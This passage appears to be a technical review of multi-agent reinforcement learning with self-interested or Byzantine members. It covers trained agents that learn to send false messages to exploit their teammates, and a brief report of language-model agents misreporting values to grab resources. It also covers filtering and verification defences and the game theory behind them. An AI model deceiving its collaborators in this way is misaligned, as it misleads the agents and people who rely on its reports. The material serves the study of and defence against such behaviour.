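$$\sum_i g^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid z) \sum_i A^i(s)\right],$$

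because the logarithms of the separate action probabilities add up to the logarithm of the joint probability. This is the usual update for a single learner that controls the whole team and receives the sum of its rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok's Lemma 1 follows from a known result about such learners: with probability one, the policies converge to a local maximum of the summed returns, which is also a local maximum of the team average.

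The self-interested agent, $n$, uses a similar formula:

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\right]$$

Training now uses only agent $n$'s own advantage and changes only its own settings $\theta^n$. Lemma 2 states that these settings converge to a local maximum of agent $n$'s own return, and its proof is the same as that of Lemma 1. Both lemmas assume a particular kind of critic and sufficiently slow updates. The experiments used a modified learning rule, proximal policy optimisation, so the lemmas explain the method's aim but do not guarantee the results.

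The sum in the second formula still includes the teammates' actions. Agent $n$ cannot change their policies, but its message $m^n$ is one of the inputs to those policies. By the chain rule, the term for teammate $j$ contains

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^j}{\partial m^n} \cdot \frac{\partial m^n}{\partial \theta^n}.$$

The first factor measures how the message changes the teammate's behaviour, and the second how agent $n$ can change the message.

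For example, suppose a teammate is choosing between two corridors, and $m^n$ is a single number. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to the log-odds that the teammate goes left. If $p$ is the probability of going left, the expected push on the message is

$$p(1-p)\,(A^n_{\text{left}} - A^n_{\text{right}}).$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and agent $n$'s advantage is 3 when the teammate goes left and −3 when it goes right, the push is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so agent $n$ learns to raise the number. The formula has no term for whether the message matches what agent $n$ saw.

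This calculation requires access to the teammates' networks during training. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out that a channel carrying continuous numbers turns the agents into one large network, effectively giving each access to the others' internal states. If the agents exchange discrete symbols instead, each has to learn from its rewards alone. A self-interested robot that joined a team of strangers would normally have to learn this second way, which is harder.

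### Three tasks and their returns

In standard coverage, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which obstacles fill 40 per cent of the cells. An agent earns 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid. Six agents start on the left and earn rewards only for new cells on the right. In path planning, 16 agents move through a 12-by-12 warehouse, where no two can occupy the same cell. Each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal, up to 50.

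The table gives average returns per agent over 100 test episodes. "Silent" means that the self-interested agent could not send messages to the others.

| Task | Group | All cooperative | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coverage | Cooperative | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
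| Split coverage | Cooperative | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Cooperative | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

When silent, the self-interested agent had a lower return than its teammates in every task, so selfish movement alone gave it no advantage. Its advantage came from its messages, which raised its return by 128, 229 and 112 per cent in the three tasks.

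In the coverage tasks, the messages mostly moved rewards from one agent to another. In split coverage, all six agents together covered about 265 cells whether or not the self-interested agent sent messages, but the average for the five cooperative agents fell from 47.5 to 34.8 when it did. In standard coverage, the total was about 332 cells with messages and 339 without. An engineer who watched only the team's total score could have missed the harm to the cooperative agents.

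In path planning, the messages did far more damage. The self-interested agent gained about 20 points, while its 15 teammates lost about 287 in total. Agents that misjudge where others are heading can block one another, which wastes time without benefiting any agent.

The published average of 52.9 for the all-cooperative coverage teams is probably too high. Six agents averaging 52.9 would have covered 317 cells, but half the grid contains only 288. Five times 52.9 is about 265, which matches the total in the other conditions, so the team's total was probably divided by five instead of six. The true average would then be about 44 per member, and the cooperative agents' returns would have fallen less after the self-interested agent arrived than the table shows. This does not affect the comparison between silence and messages.

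Blumenkamp and Prorok then let the cooperative agents resume training with the self-interested agent present, but kept the self-interested agent's policy fixed. The cooperative agents learned to counteract its messages. Their returns recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1, while the self-interested agent earned less than it had when silent. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work, so the recovery does not show that a team could keep counteracting an agent that also revised its messages.

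### What the messages contained

A rise in return does not prove that the messages were false, since an agent might also gain by sending useful information. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore trained another neural network, the interpreter, to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on 50,000 samples of the cooperative agents' messages, for which they knew the true observations, and then applied it to the self-interested agent's messages.

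The interpreter reconstructed the cooperative agents' observations much more accurately than the self-interested agent's. The self-interested agent's messages decoded to a false map of the cells it had visited in the coverage tasks, and to a false goal in path planning.

A mismatch could also mean the agent had invented a private code that the interpreter could not read. That would matter little here, because the teammates' policies were fixed, so they still read every message in the code they had learned together. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter on the output of the graph neural network to recover each agent's estimate of what the whole team had covered. When the self-interested agent sent messages, its teammates' estimates contained false information.

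The self-interested agent changed the cooperative agents' behaviour by changing what they believed about the grid. Unlike agents misled through the consensus step, the cooperative agents did not learn a different goal. Their policies would still have served the team if the messages had been true.

### When lying gains nothing

Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that misleading communication emerges when rewards come from a finite pool or agents compete for resources. They tested this by placing the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid and its teammates in the other, so that neither side could take the other's cells. The agents could still communicate across the divide. The self-interested agent learned to cover its own half, and its messages made no difference to anyone's return.

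This result follows from the gradient. If agent $n$ does equally well whichever corridor its teammate takes, $A^n_{\text{left}}$ and $A^n_{\text{right}}$ are equal, so the expected gradient on the message is zero. The agent therefore has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth.

Competition for resources also produced misleading signals under evolution, a very different method of learning. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a 2007 experiment in which Floreano and colleagues evolved teams of food-gathering robots, and the robots came to mislead their competitors.

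A sender can also gain nothing by lying when a teammate's action matters a great deal to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a minimal example. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds, and a receiver has to choose the matching action. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each therefore earns 0.5 on average if the receiver guesses without a message, 1 if the sender reports the state truthfully, and 0 if the receiver believes a lie.

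Suppose instead that only one of two charging stations works, the state determines which, and both robots want to charge there. A robot earns 1 if it has the working station to itself and 0.5 if it has to share. If the teammate believes whatever the sender reports, the sender earns 0.5 by telling the truth and 1 by lying. If the teammate ignores the messages and guesses, the sender earns 0.75 on average and the teammate 0.25. Lying therefore benefits the sender only as long as the teammate believes it, which fits the recovery that Blumenkamp and Prorok saw after retraining.

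### Partly shared interests

Most teams fall between these two cases. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff or bind the sender. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide.

Suppose a scout robot finds a spill on a one-kilometre road and reports its position to a cleaning robot. The spill is equally likely to be anywhere on the road. If the spill is at $\theta$ and the cleaner stops at $y$, the cleaner loses $(y-\theta)^2$. The scout also wants the cleaner near the spill, but would prefer it to stop a small distance $b$ past the spill, so the scout loses $(y-\theta-b)^2$.

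Let $b$ be 0.1 kilometres. If the cleaner believed exact reports, a scout that saw the spill at 0.2 would report 0.3. A cleaner that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the scout would then exaggerate further. Exact reporting therefore cannot last, but the scout can still report truthfully in coarser terms. Suppose it reports only whether the spill is in the first 0.3 kilometres or beyond, and the cleaner goes to the middle of the reported stretch, at 0.15 or 0.65. A scout that sees the spill at 0.2 wants the cleaner at 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports the near stretch. If the spill is at the boundary, 0.3, the scout wants the cleaner at 0.4, halfway between the two stops, and is indifferent between the two reports.

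In general, the largest number of stretches $N$ that the messages can distinguish is the largest whole number satisfying

$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

A bias of 0.05 allows three stretches and a bias of 0.1 allows two. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the messages convey nothing. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

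The scout itself is worse off because the cleaner cannot trust exact reports. With two stretches, the scout's average loss is about 0.041. It would be 0.01 if the scout gave exact reports and the cleaner believed them.

The example shows that a conflict of interest is not enough to make lying beneficial. The robots disagree about every spill, yet neither gains by departing from the coarse reports, because the cleaner already allows for the scout's bias. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents made no such allowance because they had learned to interpret messages in a fully cooperative team.

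### Whether trained agents behave as the theory predicts

The equilibrium result describes behaviour that agents have no reason to change, but they may not learn that behaviour. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped trained agents to bargain when they cared about each other's rewards, but not when they were self-interested. Self-interested agents did learn to negotiate fairly when messages were verifiable and binding. In contrast, *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that partly competing agents trained with standard methods learned to communicate through cheap talk, and that the amount of communication rose with the degree of cooperation.

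Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, trained a sender in a version of Sobel and Crawford's game with 21 possible states. The sender learned by trial and error from its own payoffs, without access to the receiver's internal workings. The receiver, which did not learn, always had access to the sender's current policy and played the best response to it.

When the sender and receiver had the same interests, the sender learned to inform the receiver even if its first messages were meaningless. In all 1,000 such runs, the pair achieved at least 98 per cent of the benefit of full disclosure. But because the sender occasionally sent random messages to explore, the receiver treated all messages with some caution, and the sender learned to overstate extreme values to compensate. An inaccurate message is therefore not always a sign of conflicting interests.

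With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender never settled on a fixed policy. It used one message for all states above a threshold. In each state below the threshold, it learned to send the message associated with a higher state. The receiver adjusted, the sender exaggerated again, and the meanings of the messages kept shifting. Calvano and colleagues proved that learning does not settle at any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria once the bias exceeds a small value.

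These results support the link between conflicting interests and persistent misreporting, but they do not show that misreporting deceives a receiver that keeps adapting to it. On average, both agents earned more than in the best of Sobel and Crawford's equilibria, because the shifting messages still conveyed a great deal of information. This also counts against Garrido-Merchán's claim that no architecture can exceed the equilibrium bound, since the bound applies to stable communication and this sender never became stable. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar misreporting between language-model agents, one of which altered the values it passed on to take the best cells itself.

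The two experiments differ most in how quickly the receivers respond. Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative agents could not adjust while the self-interested agent was learning, and it exploited them heavily. Calvano and colleagues' receiver adjusted at once and remained well informed. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that lagged behind the sender would learn less from its messages, but they did not test this. A team that stops learning once it is in use is in the same position as Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents before retraining.

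## Can the team protect its objective by filtering what members report?

A member that never averages its estimates with its teammates' can take over the team because the others give its estimates the same weight whatever they contain. If each agent checks the numbers it receives and leaves out suspicious ones, this filtering can stop one adversary from setting the team's objective. But it also excludes honest members whose rewards are unusual, and no method that reliably excludes liars can always avoid this.

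### Trimming a list of numbers

The simplest filter is the trimmed mean. The designers choose $H$, the maximum number of adversaries they want the team to withstand. Each agent sorts the values it holds, discards the $H$ largest and the $H$ smallest, and averages the rest. Suppose $H$ is 1 and an agent holds 3, 4, 5 and 6 from honest members and 1,000 from an adversary. The plain average is 203.6. After discarding 3 and 1,000, the agent gets 5, close to the honest average of 4.5.

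An adversary that knows the rule will send a less conspicuous number, such as 5.9. The agent then discards 3 and 6 and keeps the adversary's number. This does little harm, because any surviving number lies between two honest ones. If an adversary's number survives, the agent has discarded $H$ others that are at least as large. At most $H-1$ of those came from other adversaries, so at least one came from an honest member. The same argument applies at the lower end.

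The filtered average therefore always equals some weighted average of honest values alone. For example, including 5.9 has the same effect as including one tenth of the honest 5 and nine tenths of the honest 6. The adversary can no longer insert any number it likes, but it can still change how much weight each honest member's value gets.

In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a common variant in which an agent always keeps its own value and discards up to $H$ higher values and up to $H$ lower ones.

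### Why trimming each parameter separately fails

The agents exchange lists of parameters, and trimming each parameter separately, though the obvious extension, can go wrong. Figura and colleagues gave a small example in their later paper on defences. Three cooperative agents and one Byzantine agent can all communicate with one another, and $H$ is 1. The environment is in state 0 half the time and state 1 otherwise. Cooperative agent $i$ receives a reward of $i$ in state 0 and $i-4$ in state 1, so the team averages are 2 and −2. Each agent estimates the team reward as $x + ys$, where $s$ is the state. The correct parameters are $x = 2$ and $y = -4$, but the Byzantine agent always sends $x = 5$ and $y = -10$.

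The adversary reports the highest $x$ and the lowest $y$, so the others discard both numbers every time. They also discard the lowest $x$ and the highest $y$, which come from honest members. This pushes $x$ up and $y$ down, even though the adversary's numbers never enter an average.

We can work out where the estimates settle. Suppose the three cooperative agents hold the same $x$ and $y$ before a step. In state 0, agent $i$ moves $x$ in proportion to its error, $i - x$. Trimming leaves agents 2 and 3, whose average error is $2.5 - x$. In state 1, agent $i$'s error is $i - 4 - x - y$, and it moves both parameters by that amount times the learning rate. For $x$, trimming again leaves agents 2 and 3, but for $y$ it leaves agents 1 and 2. The estimates stop changing on average when

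$$(2.5 - x) + (-1.5 - x - y) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2.5 - x - y = 0,$$

which gives $x = 3.5$ and $y = -6$. The agents then estimate the team reward in state 0 at 3.5, although no cooperative agent ever receives more than 3 there. Figura and colleagues found the same kind of overestimate in their simulation. The guarantee that a filtered value stays within the honest range holds for each parameter, but not for the reward estimate that the parameters produce together.

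### Reducing each message to one number

Figura and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that an honest update has a predictable form. All agents describe a situation with the same features $f$, and an honest agent changes its parameters only in the direction of $f$, by its learning rate times its error. The receiver knows $f$ and the learning rate, so it can estimate the error from the parameters it receives. For the reward estimate, agent $i$ calculates

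$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{f^{\top}(\tilde\lambda^{j} - \lambda^{i})}{\alpha_v \lVert f \rVert^2},$$

where $\tilde\lambda^j$ is what agent $j$ sent and $\lambda^i$ is what agent $i$ held before the step. This calculation is called a projection. It measures how far agent $j$'s parameters lie from agent $i$'s in the direction of $f$ and ignores every other difference.

Suppose two agents both hold $x = 2.5$ and $y = -5$, the learning rate is 0.1 and the environment is in state 1, where $f = (1, 1)$. Agent 2 expected −2.5 but receives −2, so its error is 0.5. It adds 0.05 to each parameter and sends 2.55 and −4.95. The receiver subtracts its own values, adds the two differences to get 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, divides by 0.1 × 2 and recovers the error of 0.5. The result is exact if the two agents held the same values before the step, and approximate otherwise.

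Each agent then trims these numbers, averages the ones that remain and changes its parameters in the direction of $f$ by the averaged error. It does the same for its critic. A Byzantine agent can still send any list of parameters, but its teammates reduce the list to one number before deciding whether to use it.

In the example with two states, the agents now apply the same averaged error to both parameters in state 1. If we again discard the largest and smallest numbers outright, the estimates settle at $x = 2.5$ and $y = -5$, so the agents expect 2.5 in state 0 and −2.5 in state 1. Both figures are within the range of rewards that cooperative agents receive, but each is still wrong by 0.5. Projection prevents the adversary from combining parameters into an estimate outside the honest range, but it doesn't remove the error caused by discarding honest values.

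Other rules for combining lists of parameters come from distributed machine learning, in which many computers send updates to a central one. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance from all the lists received. Krum picks one received list that lies close to a group of others. Figura and colleagues point out that all these rules only limit the error.

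The coordinate-wise median has the same weakness as separate trimming. If three members send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which no weighted average of their lists could produce. Methods that remove the adversaries' effect entirely need honest members in proportion to the number of adversaries times the number of parameters, which is impractical for a critic with thousands of parameters. Projection avoids this requirement because the agents filter only single numbers.

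### How many links the team needs

At every step, an agent that trims discards up to $2H$ of the values it receives. If it has only two neighbours and $H$ is 1, it may ignore both. A team that trims therefore needs more links than one that doesn't.

Figura and colleagues require the network to be $(2H+1)$-robust. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. With $r = 2H+1$, that agent can discard $2H$ values and still use at least one from outside. This prevents the team from splitting into two groups that agree internally and ignore each other.

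With one adversary, the network must be 3-robust. Five agents with two-way links meet this condition if all ten possible links work or if any one fails, but not if two fail. If the links between agents 1 and 2 and between agents 3 and 4 fail, we can put agents 1 and 3 in one group and agents 2 and 4 in another. Each of them then has only two neighbours outside its group, so the network is not 3-robust. The condition also fails if the two broken links share an agent, because that agent has only two neighbours left. A fully connected team needs at least $4H+1$ members to withstand $H$ adversaries, so it needs at least nine members to withstand two.

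Checking a large network is difficult because the definition refers to every pair of separate groups. Five agents form 90 such pairs, and 20 agents form about 1.7 billion. An algorithm need not check every pair, but Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, cite a proof that the problem is co-NP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast on every large network. Designers who choose the links themselves can avoid the check by starting from a small robust network and linking each new member to at least $r$ existing ones, but a team of moving robots whose links come and go can't rely on this method.

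### What the filter guarantees

Figura and colleagues proved that the cooperative agents come to agree with probability one if there are at most $H$ Byzantine agents, the network is $(2H+1)$-robust and the agents use linear estimates. Under these conditions, the cooperative agents' estimates also end up within a bounded distance of the best fit to their average reward. Their policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum of the team-average objective, which averages over cooperative agents only, given what the Byzantine agents do.

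The Byzantine agents may send any messages. The proof's only restriction on their behaviour is that their policies must change more slowly than the cooperative agents' estimates and eventually stop changing. Otherwise the cooperative agents keep adapting to a changing environment, and their policies may never settle.

Lee and Panagou observe that the size of the neighbourhood is generally hard to determine. A bounded error doesn't guarantee a good decision, because it can reverse the choice between two plans whose values differ by less than the error.

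### Four tests on the grid

Figura and colleagues tested a version for neural networks on the six-by-six grid with five agents. They ran each scenario with $H = 0$ (projection without trimming) and with $H = 1$, and averaged the results over five random seeds, with 10,000 episodes of 20 steps per run. The greedy agent accepts no estimates, the faulty agent sends constant values, and the strategic agent tries to lower its teammates' returns.

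| Scenario | Cooperative agents with $H = 0$ | Cooperative agents with $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | Nearly optimal policies | Nearly optimal policies |
| One greedy agent | Maximise the greedy agent's objective and do poorly | Maximise their own team's objective |
| One faulty agent | Do poorly | Avoid the damage |
| One strategic agent | Learn to minimise their own returns | Nearly optimal policies |

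Every team used projection, and those with $H = 0$ still did poorly, so projection doesn't protect a team unless its agents also trim. The experiment doesn't show how much projection adds to trimming, because no team used trimming alone. The 2021 paper's evidence on that point is its two-state example.

The experiment also goes beyond the proofs. A neural network learns its own features, so agents no longer share a fixed $f$. Figura and colleagues therefore applied projection only to the last layer of each network and trimmed the parameters of the earlier layers separately, which is the method they warn against in their own example. They let the adversaries' policies keep changing and don't say whether their communication network, which had one-way links, was 3-robust. The defence worked against all three attacks, though the theorems don't guarantee that it would.

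In the all-cooperative team, trimming did not seem to hurt performance, probably because agents on the grid affect one another's rewards only by colliding. Each agent also keeps its own error when it trims in the last layer. Teammates may therefore ignore the low reward of an agent far from its target, but that agent still learns from the reward how to reach the target.

### The discarded dissenter

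The drawback of filtering becomes visible when a plan affects members very differently. Suppose four honest members and one Byzantine member are considering a plan. Three honest members value it at 4 each, and the fourth values it at −20. The Byzantine member reports 4. The alternative, doing nothing, is worth 0 to everyone.

The four honest reports average (4 + 4 + 4 − 20)/4 = −2, so the team should do nothing. With $H = 1$, the agents discard −20 and one of the 4s. The remaining reports average 4, so the agents adopt the plan. The plain average of all five reports is −0.8, which would have led to the right choice.

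The variant in which agents keep their own values only delays this result. The three members that hold 4 discard −20 and stay at 4. The dissenter discards one 4 and averages its own −20 with the three remaining 4s, which gives −2. If the agents continue averaging without new rewards, the dissenter's estimate rises to 2.5, then to 3.625, and approaches 4. The dissenter ends up with an estimate that favours a plan that gives it a reward of −20. It has no influence on the final estimate, just as the cooperative agents had none when one member refused to average.

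The Byzantine member had almost no effect on this result. If it were honest and valued the plan at 4, the average over all five members would be −0.8, and the filter would still give 4. The filter would also give 4 if the dissenter lost 2,000 instead of 20. A team that trims therefore pursues a somewhat different objective from the one its designers wrote down, even when every member is honest. It roughly maximises what typical members gain and gives little weight to a large loss for one member.

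Figura and colleagues' proof leads to the same conclusion. The bound on the error grows with the differences between the cooperative members' rewards. If those members always receive identical rewards, the estimates converge to the correct solution, whatever the Byzantine agents send. Trimming replaces the equal weights on cooperative members with unequal ones, but a weighted average of identical numbers is the same whatever the weights. When three members value a plan at 4 and one at −20, different weights can give any average from −20 to 4.

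Trimming therefore works best for teams whose members have nearly the same objective, such as sensors that all measure the same temperature. It can mislead teams whose members receive different rewards, which are the teams the networked method is designed for.

### Why no method can always recover the honest average

A better filter might seem able to tell a dissenter from a liar. But the five reports in the example, four of 4 and one of −20, could arise in several ways:

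- The member reporting −20 is honest and one of the others is Byzantine. The honest average is −2.
- The member reporting −20 is Byzantine and wants to block a good plan. The honest average is 4.
- All five are honest. The average is −0.8.

An agent that sees only these reports must give the same answer in all three cases, so it will be wrong in at least two.

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, proved that when some agents are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest members will learn the value of their own average reward. Their proof concerns evaluating a policy that the agents have already fixed. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result more broadly, as showing that learning optimal policies is generally impossible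 in that setting.

Their assumptions favour the team. Every agent can communicate with every other, rewards contain no randomness, and the Byzantine agents act as agreed and lie only in their messages. The theorem doesn't cover the choice of policy, but the five reports show why that can go wrong too. Doing nothing is right only if the dissenter is honest, and the other members can't tell whether it is.

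Hairi and colleagues then weakened the goal from the equal average to any weighted average of the honest members' rewards that gives enough members a positive weight. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than $h - f$ of the $h$ honest members, where $f$ is the largest possible number of Byzantine agents. For four honest members and one Byzantine agent, the limit is three.

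The dissenter example shows why the limit exists. If −20 is a lie, every honest member values the plan at 4, so any weighted average of honest values is 4. An algorithm that always returns such an average must therefore return 4 for these five reports. If −20 is true, the algorithm receives the same reports and still returns 4, which gives the honest dissenter zero weight.

So every method that keeps liars out completely, not just trimming, must sometimes discard a dissenter. A team could instead give the dissenter some weight by accepting −0.8, but then a liar could block any plan with an extreme report.

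Su and Vaidya (2015) proved this limit in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* for groups that seek the number with the lowest average cost when each member knows only its own cost function. They also gave a simple algorithm that guarantees a meaningful weight to some of the honest members. The number of members with this guarantee is at least half the whole group, rounded up, minus the actual number of Byzantine agents. In a team of five with one Byzantine agent, that is at least two of the four honest members. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits Su and Vaidya with the first formal statement of the problem.

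In the second part of the same work, Su and Vaidya considered members whose cost functions are mixtures of a few shared ones. This overlap can reduce the harm from filtering. If two warehouse robots both lose time when an aisle is blocked, a filter that discards one robot's report may keep the other's, so the team still takes the blocked aisle into account.

### Comparing copies that travel by different routes

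The two 2026 papers by Lee and Panagou describe algorithms that recover exactly the solution the team would have reached without an attack. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the papers assume a weaker attacker. All agents cooperate and follow the algorithm, and the attacker can only alter or delete messages in transit, up to $F$ transmissions at each step.

Under these conditions, the agents don't need to judge whether a number looks plausible. They need to know only whether it is the number that the sender sent, which they can check by obtaining several copies. In the actor-critic version, each step of communication works as follows:

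1. Each agent sends its updated estimates, labelled with its name, to all its neighbours.
2. Each agent forwards the messages it has received to its own neighbours.
3. Each agent collects the copies of every member's message, at most one from each neighbour.
4. It accepts a message if enough of the copies are identical.
5. It averages the accepted estimates with its own.

Suppose $F$ is 1 and three routes connect agents 1 and 4, one direct and two through other agents. The attacker can corrupt only one copy of a message, so agent 1 still receives at least two identical true copies. If agent 1 requires two identical copies, it accepts the true message and never a false one. In general, $2F+1$ routes are enough, and an agent should require $F+1$ identical copies.

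The algorithm must also ensure that acceptance is mutual. Trimming often makes communication one-sided; for example, agent 1 may discard agent 4's value while agent 4 keeps agent 1's. Agent 1 then has more influence than agent 4, and the team no longer maximises the plain average. Lee and Panagou prevent this with a condition on the network. When agents require $F+1$ identical copies, any two agents must have either at least $2F+1$ routes of one or two links between them or none, so that they either always accept each other's messages or never do. These accepted exchanges must also connect the whole team. Each agent gives every accepted message a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of agents, and keeps the remaining weight for its own estimate. All members then have equal influence.

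Lee and Panagou proved that when the agents' estimates are linear, they converge to the same values as they would without an attack, and the agents' policies settle at a resting point of the attack-free learning process. This holds however the attacker behaves over time, as long as it stays within its limit of $F$ transmissions.

Their condition is much easier to check than robustness. A computer can count the routes between every pair of agents by multiplying the table of links by itself, which takes about 8,000 multiplications for 20 agents. A suitable network is also easy to build, by choosing $2F+1$ agents as hubs and linking them to everyone. For ten agents and $F = 1$, this takes three hubs and 24 of the 45 possible links.

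The Q-learning version is more demanding. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state and picks the action with the lowest estimate. Here the attacker can corrupt $F$ links in both directions in each round. Up to $2F$ agents may therefore receive a false message and unknowingly forward it, and the attacker can forge $F$ more copies in the second round. An agent can receive $3F$ false copies, so it must require $3F+1$ identical ones. With $F = 1$ that means four copies, and Lee and Panagou require seven routes. Their construction for ten agents uses 42 of the 45 links. Forwarding also increases communication to roughly the square of the number of neighbours.

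In one test, ten robots used Q-learning to complete six tasks in order, with two robots working on each task. The cost of a task depended on which pair the robots assigned to it. In every round, the attacker corrupted one link and inserted a value of 10,000, while true task costs were between 0 and 50. The new algorithm chose the same pair for every task as a team that was not under attack. An earlier method that discards extreme values chose a different pair for four of the six tasks.

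Lee and Panagou tested the actor-critic version on ten agents that had to form a circle around a landmark, using neural networks and five random seeds. With one or two corrupted transmissions per step, the new method earned as much as an unattacked team. Figura and colleagues' projection method and a trimmed-mean method both earned visibly less, even though the network met the robustness condition. A filter that restored nearly optimal behaviour on the grid therefore did not do so when agents had to coordinate their positions, which limits what the grid results show. However, Lee and Panagou didn't run the older methods without an attack, so some of the loss may come from discarding honest members' values rather than from the attack.

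### A dishonest sender and harmful actions

Comparing copies does not protect a team from a member with a different goal. The greedy agent's messages travel over links that no one has tampered with, so every copy is identical and its teammates accept them. Its estimates then gradually replace theirs, as in the unfiltered algorithm. Lee and Panagou exclude this case by assuming that every agent is cooperative. Their method protects a team from an attacker who tampers with its radio links, but a team with a hidden adversary still needs to filter what its members report, and such filters introduce errors.

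Even a perfect filter on messages would leave the adversary free to act. If a warehouse robot parks in the main aisle, accurate estimates only help its teammates learn the best policies available while the aisle is blocked. Figura and colleagues report policies that are nearly optimal in this sense.

Figura and colleagues say that resilience against harmful actions is difficult in their setting because the agents don't know one another's policies. They suggest that agents might identify an adversary from its actions, which every agent can see, but they don't provide a method. Their cooperative agents apply the same filter to every member at every step, without trying to identify the adversary, and respond to its actions as they would to any other feature of the environment.

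## What changes when the team expects an adversary?

A team that expects an adversary can filter messages and also choose its own actions to limit the damage the adversary's actions do. Game theorists have mostly studied this problem for an adversary that everyone can identify, where the hard part is coordinating the teammates. If the adversary could be any member, each cooperative agent also has to judge whom to rely on.

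### Two teammates against a known adversary

Suppose two teammates each pick a bit, 0 or 1, and an adversary guesses a bit. Nobody sees anyone else's choice. The team scores 1 if the teammates pick the same bit and the adversary guesses the other one, and 0 otherwise.

If the teammates always pick 1, an adversary that knows this will always guess 1 and they will never score, so they need to randomise. Suppose they pick 1 independently, with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They score with probability $pq$ if the adversary guesses 0 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it guesses 1, and the adversary will make whichever guess is worse for them. With $p = q = 1/2$, both scoring probabilities are 1/4. The teammates can't guarantee more, because the product of the two scoring probabilities, $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4.

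Half of their rounds fail because their bits differ. If both can see a coin flip that the adversary can't, they can pick 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Their bits then always match, and the adversary guesses wrong half the time, so the shared signal raises their guarantee to 1/2.

The standard solution for teammates who choose independently comes from von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. A team of $k$ members, who all receive the same payoff $u$, faces one adversary. Each member $i$ has a strategy $x_i$, which gives a probability for each of its actions, and the adversary has a strategy $y$. The team chooses the strategies with the best guaranteed result:

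$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_k}\ \min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a_1,\dots,a_k,b)\right]$$

Here each action $a_i$ is drawn independently from $x_i$, and the action $b$ is drawn from $y$. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the adversary's strategy also ensures that no teammate can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the bit game, the adversary has to guess 0 and 1 equally often, because if it always guessed 0, a teammate would switch to always picking 1. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) showed that such equilibria also exist in a class of games with infinitely many strategies.

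A team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The bit game also has a Nash equilibrium that is much worse for the team, in which both teammates always pick 1 and the adversary always guesses 1. The team never scores, but a teammate who switched to 0 alone would only create a mismatch. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that, more generally, no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than the team-maxmin one, but the worst can be far worse.

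The value of a shared signal grows with the size of the team. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, analysed a version in which $k$ teammates, each with $m$ actions, score only if they all pick the one action that beats the adversary. The team can guarantee a $1/m^k$ chance of scoring if its members choose independently, and a $1/m$ chance if they share a signal. For five teammates with two actions each, the chance is 1/32 without the signal and 1/2 with it.

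### Coordinating before play or during it

In a game with several moves, it also matters when the teammates communicate. Suppose the adversary in the bit game guesses first and a third teammate, a lookout, sees the guess. If the teammates can only agree on a plan before play, they can't coordinate on what the lookout sees, so they can still guarantee only 1/2. If the lookout can send messages during play, it can tell the others which bit to pick, and they score every time.

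Celli and Gatti compared how hard it is to find the team's best strategy in each case.

| Communication | Guarantee in the bit game with a lookout | Finding the best strategy in games with several moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | Hard, and hard even to approximate |
| Before play only | 1/2 | Hard |
| Before and during play | 1 | Possible in polynomial time |

"Hard" means no known algorithm is fast on every large game. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

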